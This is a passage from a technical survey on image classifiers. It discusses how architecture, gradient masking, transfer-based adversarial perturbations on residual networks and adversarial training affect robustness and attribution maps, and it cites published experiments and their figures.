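Larger networks usually do better in adversarial training. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 39.4% with ReLU and from 42.3% to 46.0% with SiLU. A wider network, ResNeXt-50, reached 36.7% with ReLU and 45.1% with SiLU. ResNet-50 with SiLU was more robust than ResNet-152 with ReLU, even though ResNet-152 is about three times as deep.

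Increasing the image size from 224 to 380 pixels per side also raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy, by 3.9 points with ReLU and 1.8 points with SiLU. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the √d rule for untrained networks. However, larger photographs contain more detail, unlike enlarged copies of small ones, and adversarial training can suppress the growth of the gradient.

Robustness also depends on how layers and channels are distributed through the network. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) varied the three stages of a 34-layer wide ResNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Narrowing the last stage could improve robustness, while narrowing either earlier stage generally harmed it. Removing layers had a similar effect. A smaller network can therefore be more robust than a larger one of the same family, though removing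 too many filters from the last stage reduced robustness.

*RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in ResNet-50, whose four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The most robust arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks. Networks with five or six stages were significantly less robust. Settings that worked best individually did not always work well together, so the benefits of separate changes can't simply be added.

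Two more studies redesigned the residual block. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that many improvements developed for ordinary training also help in adversarial training, sometimes after small modifications. *Robust Principles* (2023) combines suitable ranges of depth and width with a convolutional stem and a modified residual block that uses smooth activations. These changes raised ResNet-101's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.8% to 46.3%. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were only 1 to 3 points.

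All these networks keep their residual connections, so the gains show the value of particular changes within a residual design, but not whether residual networks are more robust than plain ones.

### When a small gradient hides vulnerability

A network can have a small gradient and still be easy to fool, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixels. Yet changing a pixel from 0.149 to 0.151 changes the rounded value from 0.1 to 0.2. The attacker can get around this by treating the rounding as the identity function in the backward pass.

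High confidence can also mask the gradient. With two classes and a score gap of 4, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 0.018 times as large as the gradient of the gap, because the wrong class has probability 0.018. Multiplying all class scores by 10 widens the gap to 40 and shrinks the loss gradient to about 4×10⁻¹⁷ times the size of the original gap's gradient. The network's predictions stay the same, and the same perturbations still fool it. An attack that uses the gradient of the gap avoids this problem.

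A single gradient step can miss a stronger perturbation even when the gradient is accurate. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the score at (2, 1) is 4 and the gradient is (2, 1). If each pixel may change by up to 1, the step goes to (3, 2), where the first-order formula predicts a maximum score of 7. But the score at (1, 2), which is also within the limit, is 9 because a different ReLU switches on there.

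Researchers use repeated steps and check that the attack succeeds more often with more steps or a larger limit on the perturbation. The ResNet-50 with SiLU had an accuracy of 48.7% against 5 steps of PGD, 43.7% against 10 and 42.3% against 200, so testing with only 5 steps would have overstated its robustness by more than 6 percentage points. Doubling the limit lowered accuracy by more than 25 points.

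ReLU seems to mask the gradient slightly. Xie and colleagues found that a single-step attack reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet-50's accuracy to 16.9%, and to 12.9% when the attack used a smooth derivative instead of ReLU's. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the difference was only 0.7 points. If PGD slightly overstates the ReLU network's robustness, the advantage of smooth activations could be a little larger than measured.

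Another check is to compute a perturbation on one network and try it on another. Galloway and colleagues did this with VGG networks to see whether masking could explain the effect of batch normalization. Perturbations computed on an 11-layer VGG with batch normalization reduced the accuracy of its counterpart without normalization to 58.8%, while perturbations computed on the counterpart reduced the normalized network's accuracy to 42.4%. This is good evidence that the networks without normalization don't have masked gradients, since their gradients produced the more effective perturbations. It is weaker evidence that batch normalization makes the attacked network more vulnerable, because the two tests used different perturbations. When the same perturbations from the 11-layer network without normalization were used on two 13-layer VGGs, the one with batch normalization was more accurate,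 at 42.9% against 37.8%.

### Architecture, training and size

Training alone can make a large difference. Under the single-step attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 16.9%, while an adversarially trained one had 48.7%. This gap of about 32 percentage points is much larger than the differences between the adversarially trained variants of ResNet-50.

Training also matters among the most robust networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with a fixed collection of attacks called AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular network. This reduces the risk that gradient masking inflates a score. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older version of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table, with entries up to about 2024. The top two networks are both 70-layer wide residual networks trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The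 one from *Robust Principles* has a robust accuracy of 71.07%, and the standard one has 70.69%. In another training setup, *Robust Principles* reports 66.33% for its network and 65.02% for the standard one. The change in training therefore raised robust accuracy by about 5 points for either architecture, compared with about 1 point or less for the change in architecture.

These scores are historical and don't show how convolutional networks rank in 2026. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared ConvNeXt with vision Transformers on ImageNet. ConvNeXt became significantly more robust with a better training procedure and a few ordinary convolutions in place of its initial split into patches. This modified ConvNeXt was the most robust when attacks limited the change per pixel, while a Transformer that began with the same kind of convolutions was the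 most robust to types of attack not used in training.

Network size is a separate factor, and studies of it measure different things. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found no correlation between parameter count and its measure of a network's reliance on robust features. Three vision Transformers scored higher on this measure than the convolutional networks. The lack of correlation agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that size alone is a poor guide to robustness across architecture families, but it doesn't contradict the gains from enlarging one architecture under the same adversarial training.

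*NERO-Net* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to design robust convolutional networks, points out that adversarial training also makes it difficult to tell how much robustness the architecture itself provides. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) studies architecture without adversarial training, using convolutions that respond consistently when the image rotates or changes scale. It argues that these layers regularize the gradient and improve the CLEVER robustness score. But CLEVER estimates how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction from gradients sampled near the image, so gradient masking can make the estimate too high. Direct attacks are still necessary to confirm such gains.

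## Why do perturbations computed on residual networks transfer to other networks?

An adversarial perturbation computed on one network often fools another network with a different architecture. This is called transfer, and it shows how much of one network's gradient also applies to another. Perturbations computed on a ResNet transfer better when more of the gradient comes through the residual connections and less through the layers they bypass. The most likely reason is that routes through many non-linear layers add detail specific to one network. Similar changes to the gradient also improve transfer from some networks without residual connections.

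### What does transfer measure?

Researchers take images that the networks classify correctly, compute a perturbation for each image on a source network, and run the perturbed images through a target network. The attack does not use the target's gradient. The success rate is the share of perturbed images that the target misclassifies.

Let g be the gradient of the source's training error with respect to the pixels, and h the same gradient for the target. A single-step attack with limit ε follows the signs of g, so the target's error changes by about

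ε · Σ_i sign(g_i) · h_i.

With three pixel values, g = (3, −1, 0.5) and h = (2, 1, 1), the change is ε · (2 − 1 + 1) = 2ε. An attack that used the target's own gradient would achieve 4ε. If the signs of g and h were unrelated, the terms would mostly cancel. Successful transfer therefore suggests that the two gradients agree in sign at more pixels than expected by chance, or at least at the pixels where h is largest in magnitude.

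### Two routes through ResNet-18

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, computed perturbations on ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG-19, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. At each of the last three residual blocks, they sent the gradient backward either along the residual connection or through the layers it bypasses. Bypassing the layers of the last two blocks raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. Sending the gradient through the layers of all three blocks gave the lowest success rate.

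This is a controlled comparison of two parts of one network's gradient, because the source network, the target network and the images stay the same. It doesn't compare a residual network with a plain one.

The bypassed layers still contribute useful information about the image. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, which extends this work, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note that success falls if the whole gradient goes through the residual connections, because it then carries too little of this information.

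### Reducing the layers' share

Wu and colleagues therefore keep both routes but give the layers less weight. If J_i is the Jacobian of the layers in block i, their modified gradient is

J_head · (I + λJ_n) ⋯ (I + λJ_2)(I + λJ_1) · J_stem,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary gradient. In the path expansion described earlier, a path through the layers of k blocks is multiplied by λᵏ, so λ = 0.5 shrinks a path through ten blocks about a thousandfold.

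In the earlier example of three blocks with Jacobians of 0.2, the direct path contributes 1 out of a total of 1.728, or 58%. Setting λ = 0.5 reduces the total to 1.1³ = 1.331 and raises the direct path's share to 75%.

The smaller total doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, but some signs also change, which does affect it. For example, if the direct path contributes 0.3 at a pixel and the other paths contribute −0.5, the ordinary gradient is −0.2. Halving the other paths' contribution makes the gradient 0.05, so the attacker changes that pixel in the opposite direction. The forward pass is unaffected, and the modified gradient is no longer the true derivative of the network's error.

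The table gives success rates against Inception v3, a later version of InceptionV1, for ten steps of PGD.

| Source | Ordinary gradient | λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

With ResNet-152 as the source and λ = 0.2, the modified gradient raised the success rate against VGG-19 from 45.0% to 79.9%, while the success rate against ResNet-152 itself stayed at 99.9%.

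Wu and colleagues also conclude that having more skip connections makes perturbations more transferable. Results with the ordinary gradient give little support for this among the ResNets. Their success rates against Inception v3 all lie between 22.8% and 26.6%, and success against VGG-19 fell significantly from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. With λ = 0.5, success rises from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but ResNet-34 (16 blocks) beats ResNet-101 (33 blocks), so the number of skip connections is evidently not the only factor.

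### Beyond ResNet

The 2024 extension applies the same idea to other architectures. A vision Transformer has two residual connections per block, one around the attention layer and one around a small fully connected network, so each gets a factor λ.

Inception v3 has no residual connections, but the parallel branches in its modules have different lengths. Wang and colleagues multiply the gradient by λ at every convolution. In a module whose four branches contain one, one, two and three convolutions, the branches get weights of λ, λ, λ² and λ³. The common factor λ doesn't affect the gradient's signs, so this is equivalent to weights of 1, 1, λ and λ². The method therefore favours short branches in Inception v3, just as it favours short paths in a ResNet.

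The success rates below are for PGD, first with the ordinary gradient and then with λ = 0.6. SENet-154 is a convolutional network with residual connections, and TNT-S is a vision Transformer.

| Source | Against VGG-19 | Against SENet-154 | Against TNT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 43.5% → 56.8% | 17.8% → 37.9% | 13.3% → 23.9% |
| Inception v3 | 28.1% → 41.4% | 11.8% → 20.1% | 10.0% → 17.2% |
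| ViT-B | 14.7% → 18.9% | 7.6% → 10.7% | 26.0% → 32.6% |

The gains on Inception v3 show that the effect doesn't depend on an identity path. Wang and colleagues also report gains for MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with fully connected layers, and for P-DARTS, a network designed by automated search. The best λ was about 0.2 for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for Inception v3, so residual networks tolerate a much larger reduction.

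*Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (2023) extends the idea by creating a bypass where the network has none. It splits the filter k of an ordinary convolution into an identity filter I and a remainder k − I, then reduces only the remainder's gradient. For example, a single weight of 0.7 splits into 1 − 0.3, and halving the remainder's gradient changes the derivative from 0.7 to 0.85, while the forward pass still uses 0.7.

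### Do the direct paths carry shared information?

Wu and colleagues believe that residual connections expose low-level information that different networks share. This is plausible, since many image classifiers detect edges and simple textures in their early layers, while later layers may differ more. But Wu and colleagues inferred this from the success rates and did not measure what information the gradients carried.

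Wang and colleagues looked at SmoothGrad maps of DenseNet-121 for four photographs. They found that the highlighted areas spread from small regions to larger parts of the image as λ decreased, and they interpret this as a shift from local to global features. This differs from the claim about low-level information, because edges and textures are usually local. Four photographs are also too few to settle the question.

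Their theoretical argument is limited too. They prove that, for a single residual block with two inputs and under conditions on its derivatives, some λ below 1 aligns the gradient with the direction away from the training data at least as well as λ = 1 does. The proof doesn't cover deep networks.

Shared information alone does not easily explain one of Wu and colleagues' results. When they attacked the source network itself with a single step, so that nothing had to transfer between networks, the modified gradient worked better than the ordinary one. For ResNet-152, with λ = 0.5 and a limit of 16/255, the success rate rose from 71.5% to 76.9%. The advantage disappeared for changes below about 2/255, where the ordinary gradient is most accurate. Over larger steps, the modified gradient seems to predict the source network's behavior better.

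### Do short paths act like an ensemble?

Attacking several networks at once reliably improves transfer, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on features specific to one. Wu and colleagues obtained 86.7% success against VGG-19 by running PGD on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together, compared with 45.0% for ResNet-152 alone and 57.6% for DenseNet-201 alone. If the paths through a ResNet behave like an ensemble, as Veit and colleagues proposed, perturbations computed from its gradient might transfer better for the same reason.

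*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) describes Ghost Networks, which uses this idea by randomly perturbing the residual connections to create many variants of one network. The paper describes Wu and colleagues' method differently, as a way to reduce overfitting to the source network.

The ensemble view doesn't explain why reducing λ helps. The ordinary gradient already adds up all the paths, and a smaller λ concentrates the weight on fewer of them. A larger ensemble should transfer better, so explaining the improvement also requires assuming that short paths are better members than long ones, and explaining why they are.

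### Is the gradient closer to linear?

Short paths go through fewer ReLUs, so they are closer to linear and depend less on which units are on. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested whether this linearity matters for transfer without changing the paths. They ran the network forward as usual but computed the gradient as if some of its later ReLUs were absent.

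Their source was a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, which has no residual connections. With perturbations limited to 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the success rate rose from 64.3% to 91.6% against a wide ResNet and from 61.9% to 89.9% against a DenseNet. They also removed the ReLUs from the last two groups of convolutions and retrained the network, either by fine-tuning the original weights or from scratch. In both cases, its perturbations transferred better than the original network's. A network that is actually more linear can therefore be a better source, so the gain doesn't depend on using a false derivative.

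The method also helps separate the effect of linearity from the effect of the direct path's share of the gradient. Ignoring ReLUs in a residual block makes the gradient through its layers larger, which would reduce the direct path's share. Guo and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the layers' gradient to its original size. The table shows average attack success on ImageNet against five other networks, with ResNet-50 as the source and a perturbation limit of 0.05.

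| Gradient | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 38.6% |
| Layers' share reduced | 52.1% |
| Later ReLUs ignored | 75.5% |
| Both changes, λ = 0.5 | 78.9% |

Ignoring ReLUs helped even though it gave the direct path no extra weight, so non-linearity matters in its own right. Reducing the layers' share added 13.5 points on its own but only 3.4 when ReLUs were already ignored, so the two methods may remove some of the same network-specific detail. This overlap is uncertain because the combined method reduced the layers' share only in the blocks whose ReLUs it ignored.

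Wang, Tong and He (2023) reach a similar conclusion about max pooling as well as ReLU in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*. They argue that both cut off parts of the gradient and make it less relevant to the training error, and they report that changing the backward pass to compensate improves transfer on ImageNet. Of these explanations, non-linearity has the most direct experimental support because researchers have varied it separately from the residual connections.

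### Does the effect hold under equal conditions?

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the attacks, targets and perturbation limits differ. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested more than 30 methods on the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They used each of ten networks as the source and measured the average accuracy of the other nine on the perturbed images, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

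They repeated the test with a basic iterative attack and with a stronger one that adds momentum and randomly alters the image at every step. The first number in each cell is the result with the ordinary gradient. The second, given only where the method applies, is the result with the layers' share of the gradient reduced.

| Source | Basic attack | Stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 87.8% → 72.6% | 35.7% → 32.0% |
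| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.5% → 79.6% | 53.0% → 27.8% |
| ViT-B | 90.3% → 85.7% | 32.7% → 28.8% |
| Swin-B | 94.8% → 90.6% | 45.2% → 24.3% |
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 48.3% |
| Inception v3 | 93.7% | 58.6% |

With the stronger attack, reducing the layers' share still helps, but the gain for ResNet-50 shrinks from 15.2 points to 3.7. Other methods could therefore have produced much of the original gain. For EfficientNetV2-M and Swin-B, the gain grows.

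The benchmark also weakens the case for linearity as a general explanation. Linearity helps in some networks, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the attack. With the stronger attack, ignoring ReLUs on VGG-19 left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.2%. On EfficientNetV2-M, which uses a smooth activation function, linear backpropagation raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 90.1%, so transfer was much worse. Even with the basic attack on ResNet-50, reducing the layers' share gave slightly better transfer than ignoring ReLUs (72.6% against 75.8%), the reverse of the order Guo and colleagues found.

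### A good source is not necessarily easy to fool

Wu and colleagues call their finding a security weakness of skip connections. Their experiments show that perturbations computed from a residual network's gradient can fool other networks, but not that residual networks are themselves easier to fool. How easily a network is fooled depends on how it responds to perturbations and, as the previous section showed, has no consistent link to residual connections.

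In the benchmark, ResNet-50 was a better source of perturbations than VGG-19 under both attacks with ordinary gradients, but the two were almost equally vulnerable as targets. When Li and colleagues computed perturbations on ViT-B with the layers' share of the gradient reduced, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 30.0% and VGG-19 28.3%. Both networks use batch normalization, but they differ in more than residual connections, so those connections may not explain ResNet-50's advantage as a source. EfficientNetV2-M also has residual connections, and it was a worse source than VGG-19 with ordinary gradients.

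Adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool, can also make it a better source of perturbations that transfer. When Li and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source for the basic attack, the average accuracy of the targets fell from 87.8% to 47.5%. With the stronger attack, however, the adversarially trained source was less effective than the ordinary one, leaving the targets' average accuracy at 43.0% rather than 35.7%.

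The 18-layer plain network and ResNet-18 of Kaiming He and colleagues would allow a controlled test of both claims. Computing perturbations on each and trying them on the same set of other networks would show whether residual connections make a network a better source of transferable perturbations. Attacking both networks directly, and with perturbations from a third network, would show whether residual connections make a network easier to fool.

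## Does adversarial training change attributions more than architecture does?

Adversarial training usually changes saliency maps more than switching architectures does. It hardly changes Grad-CAM maps, which depend more on the architecture. The saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are easier to read because they follow the outlines of objects, but there is only limited evidence that they are also more correct.

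### Gradients that follow outlines

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared standard and adversarially trained networks of the same architecture: a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for part of ImageNet. The paper shows the unsmoothed gradient of the training error at each pixel. The gradients of the standard networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks showed edges and other recognizable features. Architecture can't explain this difference because it was the same within each pair.

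They also attacked both kinds of network with a much larger perturbation limit than in training. The perturbed images for the standard networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for the adversarially trained networks often looked like pictures of another class.

Other ways of making a network robust have a similar effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found readable gradients with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualizations. Testing these claims properly would require human subjects and a precise definition of alignment.

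### What adversarial training penalizes

By the first-order formula from the section on adversarial sensitivity, an attack with a limit of ε per pixel value can raise the training error E to about

E(x) + ε · Σ_i |∂E/∂x_i|.

Adversarial training minimizes roughly this sum, so a derivative stays large only where it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second.

Tsipras and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a simple classification problem in which the label is +1 or −1. One input equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak inputs, each equal to 0.04 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak input predicts the label barely better than chance, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99.99% of the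 time. A linear classifier trained in the standard way therefore learns to rely on the weak inputs.

An attacker who can change each input by 0.08 can move the average from 0.04 times the label to −0.04 times the label, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same attack can't reverse the sign of the first input, which is always 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training leads to a classifier with 95% accuracy, with or without the attack, the same accuracy that the first input alone can achieve.

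Both classifiers are linear, so both gradients are exactly correct. If the inputs were pixels, the first saliency map would be spread thinly over 10,000 of them, and the second would have a single bright spot. The second map is easier to read because its classifier uses different information.

### Why do the remaining gradients resemble the image?

A small gradient doesn't have to look like an object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, propose that robustness makes the gradient line up with the image itself. For a linear classifier with two classes, no bias and gradient g, the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

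|x · g| / ‖g‖.

They call this quantity the alignment. For the two-pixel image (3, 4), the alignment is 5 if the gradient is (3, 4), 3 if it is (1, 0) and 0 if it is (4, −3). The classifier is most robust at this image when its gradient is a multiple of the image.

In a ReLU network without biases, the same equality holds to first order if g is the gradient of the gap between the two closest class scores. The relationship is weaker if the network has biases or if g is the gradient of a single class score.

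Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on the gradient of the training error. The median alignment rose with the median robustness of the network. The gradient pointed against the image about as often as with it, so this rise reflects larger values in both directions. Within a single ImageNet network, an image's alignment had no visible correlation with its robustness, although the two did correlate on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the theory therefore describes the trend across networks but doesn't predict which images will have readable maps.

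*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a different explanation, based on the fact that natural images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. Suppose there are two pixels, which always have equal brightness in natural images, and a class score of

S = (x₁ + x₂) + c · (x₁ − x₂).

The second term is zero for every natural image, so the value of c does not affect the loss in ordinary training. If c = 5, the gradient is (6, −4), and a perturbation of (0.1, −0.1) raises the score by 1. If c = 0, the gradient is (1, 1), and the same perturbation has no effect. Making the model robust to such "off-manifold" perturbations removes the part of the gradient that is irrelevant to natural images and leaves the part that describes changes that could occur in a real photograph.

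If this account is right, too much robustness should also be harmful, because a sufficiently robust network must ignore differences between real images. On CIFAR-10, the paper compared input gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the distribution of natural images. Their visual similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment.

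The link between robustness and readable gradients seems to run in both directions. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers with an objective that directly promotes readable gradients and found that the classifiers became significantly more robust (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*).

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses classifier gradients to guide image generation, gives another reason to prefer robust networks. It cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its error or accuracy, and argues that robust classifiers resist this because their training depends on the gradients. That argument applies to the gradient of the training error. Adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but leaves all probabilities unchanged,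 even under attack, so adversarial training doesn't fully determine a saliency map based on a single class score.

### Are the maps more stable?

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied how much attribution maps depend on arbitrary settings of the attribution method. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. The table gives the average structural similarity between a map made with the reference setting and maps made with other settings, where 1 means identical. The numbers come from the paper's supplement.

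| Method and setting | InceptionV1, standard → adversarial training | ResNet-50, standard → adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.64 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.95 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| Sliding patch, patch size | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.69 |

Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area that, when blurred, removes the network's prediction. LIME blanks out random groups of segments, and the sliding-patch method blanks out one square at a time.

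For SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, adversarial training made a larger difference than the choice between the two architectures. For the sliding patch, it slightly helped InceptionV1 but made ResNet-50's maps less stable. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the robust networks are insensitive to small changes in pixel values but not to blank patches. This would also explain why LIME's improvement did not appear in all three of their similarity measures.

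Greater stability did not consistently mean better localization. With SmoothGrad, the error in locating the object was 0.263 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.257 for the robust one. With Meaningful Perturbation, the error was higher for the robust model, at 0.293 compared with 0.265. SmoothGrad's error did vary less on the robust ResNet-50 when the number of noisy copies changed, with a standard deviation of 0.061 compared with 0.114 for the standard model.

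### Five architectures and two kinds of training

The largest comparison is *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022). It evaluates 12 networks on ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and attribution map quality. The networks are standard and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, plus two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which mixes ordinary and adversarial images.

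The nine attribution methods fall into three groups. Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP use the input gradient. (SHAP estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of pixels.) CAM and Grad-CAM use the last feature map. RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and its successor Extremal Perturbation alter the image and measure how the output changes.

Nourelahi and colleagues measured the quality of the maps with four tests: insertion, deletion, the pointing game and the localization test. The pointing game checks whether the highest value in a map lies inside a box that people drew around the object. The localization test draws a box around the highlighted area and requires its overlap with the human box to exceed 50%. For the main results, they used 2,000 photographs per architecture that both versions classified correctly. They left out objects that filled more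 than half of the image, because a blob in the centre locates large objects well.

The table gives the success rates of saliency maps, with standard training first and adversarial training second.

| Architecture | Pointing game | Localization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 76.5% → 79.9% | 43.0% → 46.3% |
| InceptionV1 | 76.4% → 85.8% | 48.3% → 52.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 79.1% → 83.3% | 47.3% → 50.6% |
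| ResNet-50 | 64.5% → 86.2% | 36.5% → 54.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.2% → 86.0% | 36.0% → 56.1% |

Adversarial training improved the saliency maps of all five architectures and nearly reversed their ranking. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 had the worst saliency maps after standard training and the best after adversarial training. A ranking of architectures under standard training may therefore not hold under another kind of training.

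The table compares the average size of the change that adversarial training made with the average difference between two architectures that had the same kind of training. Both are in percentage points on the localization test.

| Method | Effect of training | Architectures that improved | Difference between architectures, standard training | Difference between architectures, adversarial training |
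| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | 9.7 | 5 of 5 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| SHAP | 9.4 | 4 of 5 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.1 | 4 of 5 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| RISE | 11.7 | 5 of 5 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| LIME | 1.4 | 1 of 5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 3.1 | 0 of 5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 4.4 | 0 of 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Adversarial training changed saliency maps more than architecture did. For Integrated Gradients, which had the larger effect depends on the networks we compare, and AlexNet's maps became considerably worse after adversarial training. For Grad-CAM, architecture mattered far more, mostly because AlexNet did very badly. Without AlexNet, the differences between architectures shrink to 2.6 and 1.9 points but remain larger than the effect of training.

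Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps gradient-based methods but not the methods that alter the image. The exception is RISE, which improved on the localization test but hardly changed on the pointing game. Part of that gain may come from its settings, because the researchers tuned RISE separately for each network and the robust networks ended up with much coarser masks, which highlight broader areas. They also ran Meaningful Perturbation for only 10 steps on the robust networks, compared with 400 or 500 on the standard ones.

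### Was ResNet-50 the best architecture?

When Nourelahi and colleagues combined the results for standard and robust networks and ranked the architectures on the four tests, ResNet-50 had the best average rank (2.25), ahead of InceptionV1 and DenseNet-161 (both 2.75). Its lead depends on the robust version. Among the standard networks, ResNet-50 came fourth in the pointing game and third in localization, averaged over eight attribution methods, and InceptionV1 came first in both. Among the robust networks, ResNet-50 came second in the pointing game and first in localization. The study did not include VGG, so it can't settle the disagreement about VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

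No network was best on every criterion. The robust ResNet-50 had the best localization, but its clean accuracy was only 56.3%, compared with 76.2% for the standard version. The AdvProp network trained with one-step attacks had the highest clean accuracy, at 77.3%, and the one trained with five-step attacks had the highest accuracy under attack, at 73.6%. The 73.6% is surprisingly high, since the fully adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached only 36.1%. Stronger attacks could well lower it.

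The five-step AdvProp network scored 91.1% on the pointing game with CAM but 58.8% with Grad-CAM. The two maps should peak at the same point on a ResNet-50, so the low score probably comes from a problem in the software or its settings.

### Are the maps more correct?

The pointing game and the localization test score a map by how well it locates the object, whether or not the network relies on it. Robust networks could therefore score better because their maps are more correct or because the networks rely more on the object.

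The insertion and deletion tests measure the network's response, but their scores depend heavily on its confidence. The robust ResNet-50 gave the correct class an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the standard one. Every robust network did better than its standard counterpart on deletion and worse on insertion, as we would expect from lower confidence alone. Across networks, the average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average confidence. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using these tests to compare networks that differ in confidence.

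Comparing two attribution methods on the same network avoids most of this problem. On the insertion test, Grad-CAM scored higher than saliency maps in all five standard networks (0.800 versus 0.585 in ResNet-50) but lower in all five robust networks (0.466 versus 0.500 in ResNet-50). This suggests adversarial training makes saliency maps more correct relative to Grad-CAM. But the deletion test showed no such reversal, and Grad-CAM did better on both versions of ResNet-50. The insertion result could also arise because robust networks are better at recognizing an object from scattered pixels.

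A stronger reason to expect some improvement is that a gradient that stays the same over a larger area around the image also predicts the effects of larger changes. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the rank correlation between the gradients before and after was about 36 times higher in the robust networks. Etmann and colleagues found that their ResNet-50s came closer to linear as robustness increased. They measured how much of the gap between the two closest class scores input times gradient accounts for. The median size of this part rose from about 40% of the median gap to almost 100%. (In the text they attribute these figures to the handwritten digits, but the caption and the rest of the discussion indicate ImageNet.) Input times gradient should therefore leave out less of the score in a robust network, although a ratio of medians doesn't guarantee this for each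 image.

None of these studies used a test that both changes the image and discards differences in confidence. The single-deletion score of Hesse and colleagues would do both.

Cleaning up a standard network's attribution map can also hide the effect of adversarial training. Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made the maps of a standard ResNet-50 up to 1.4 times more similar to the raw gradients of the robust version. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values in the backward pass, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. A user who sees only the cleaned-up map could think the network resists small perturbations when they easily fool it.

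## Why are VGG-16, ResNet-50 and InceptionV1 the usual reference networks?

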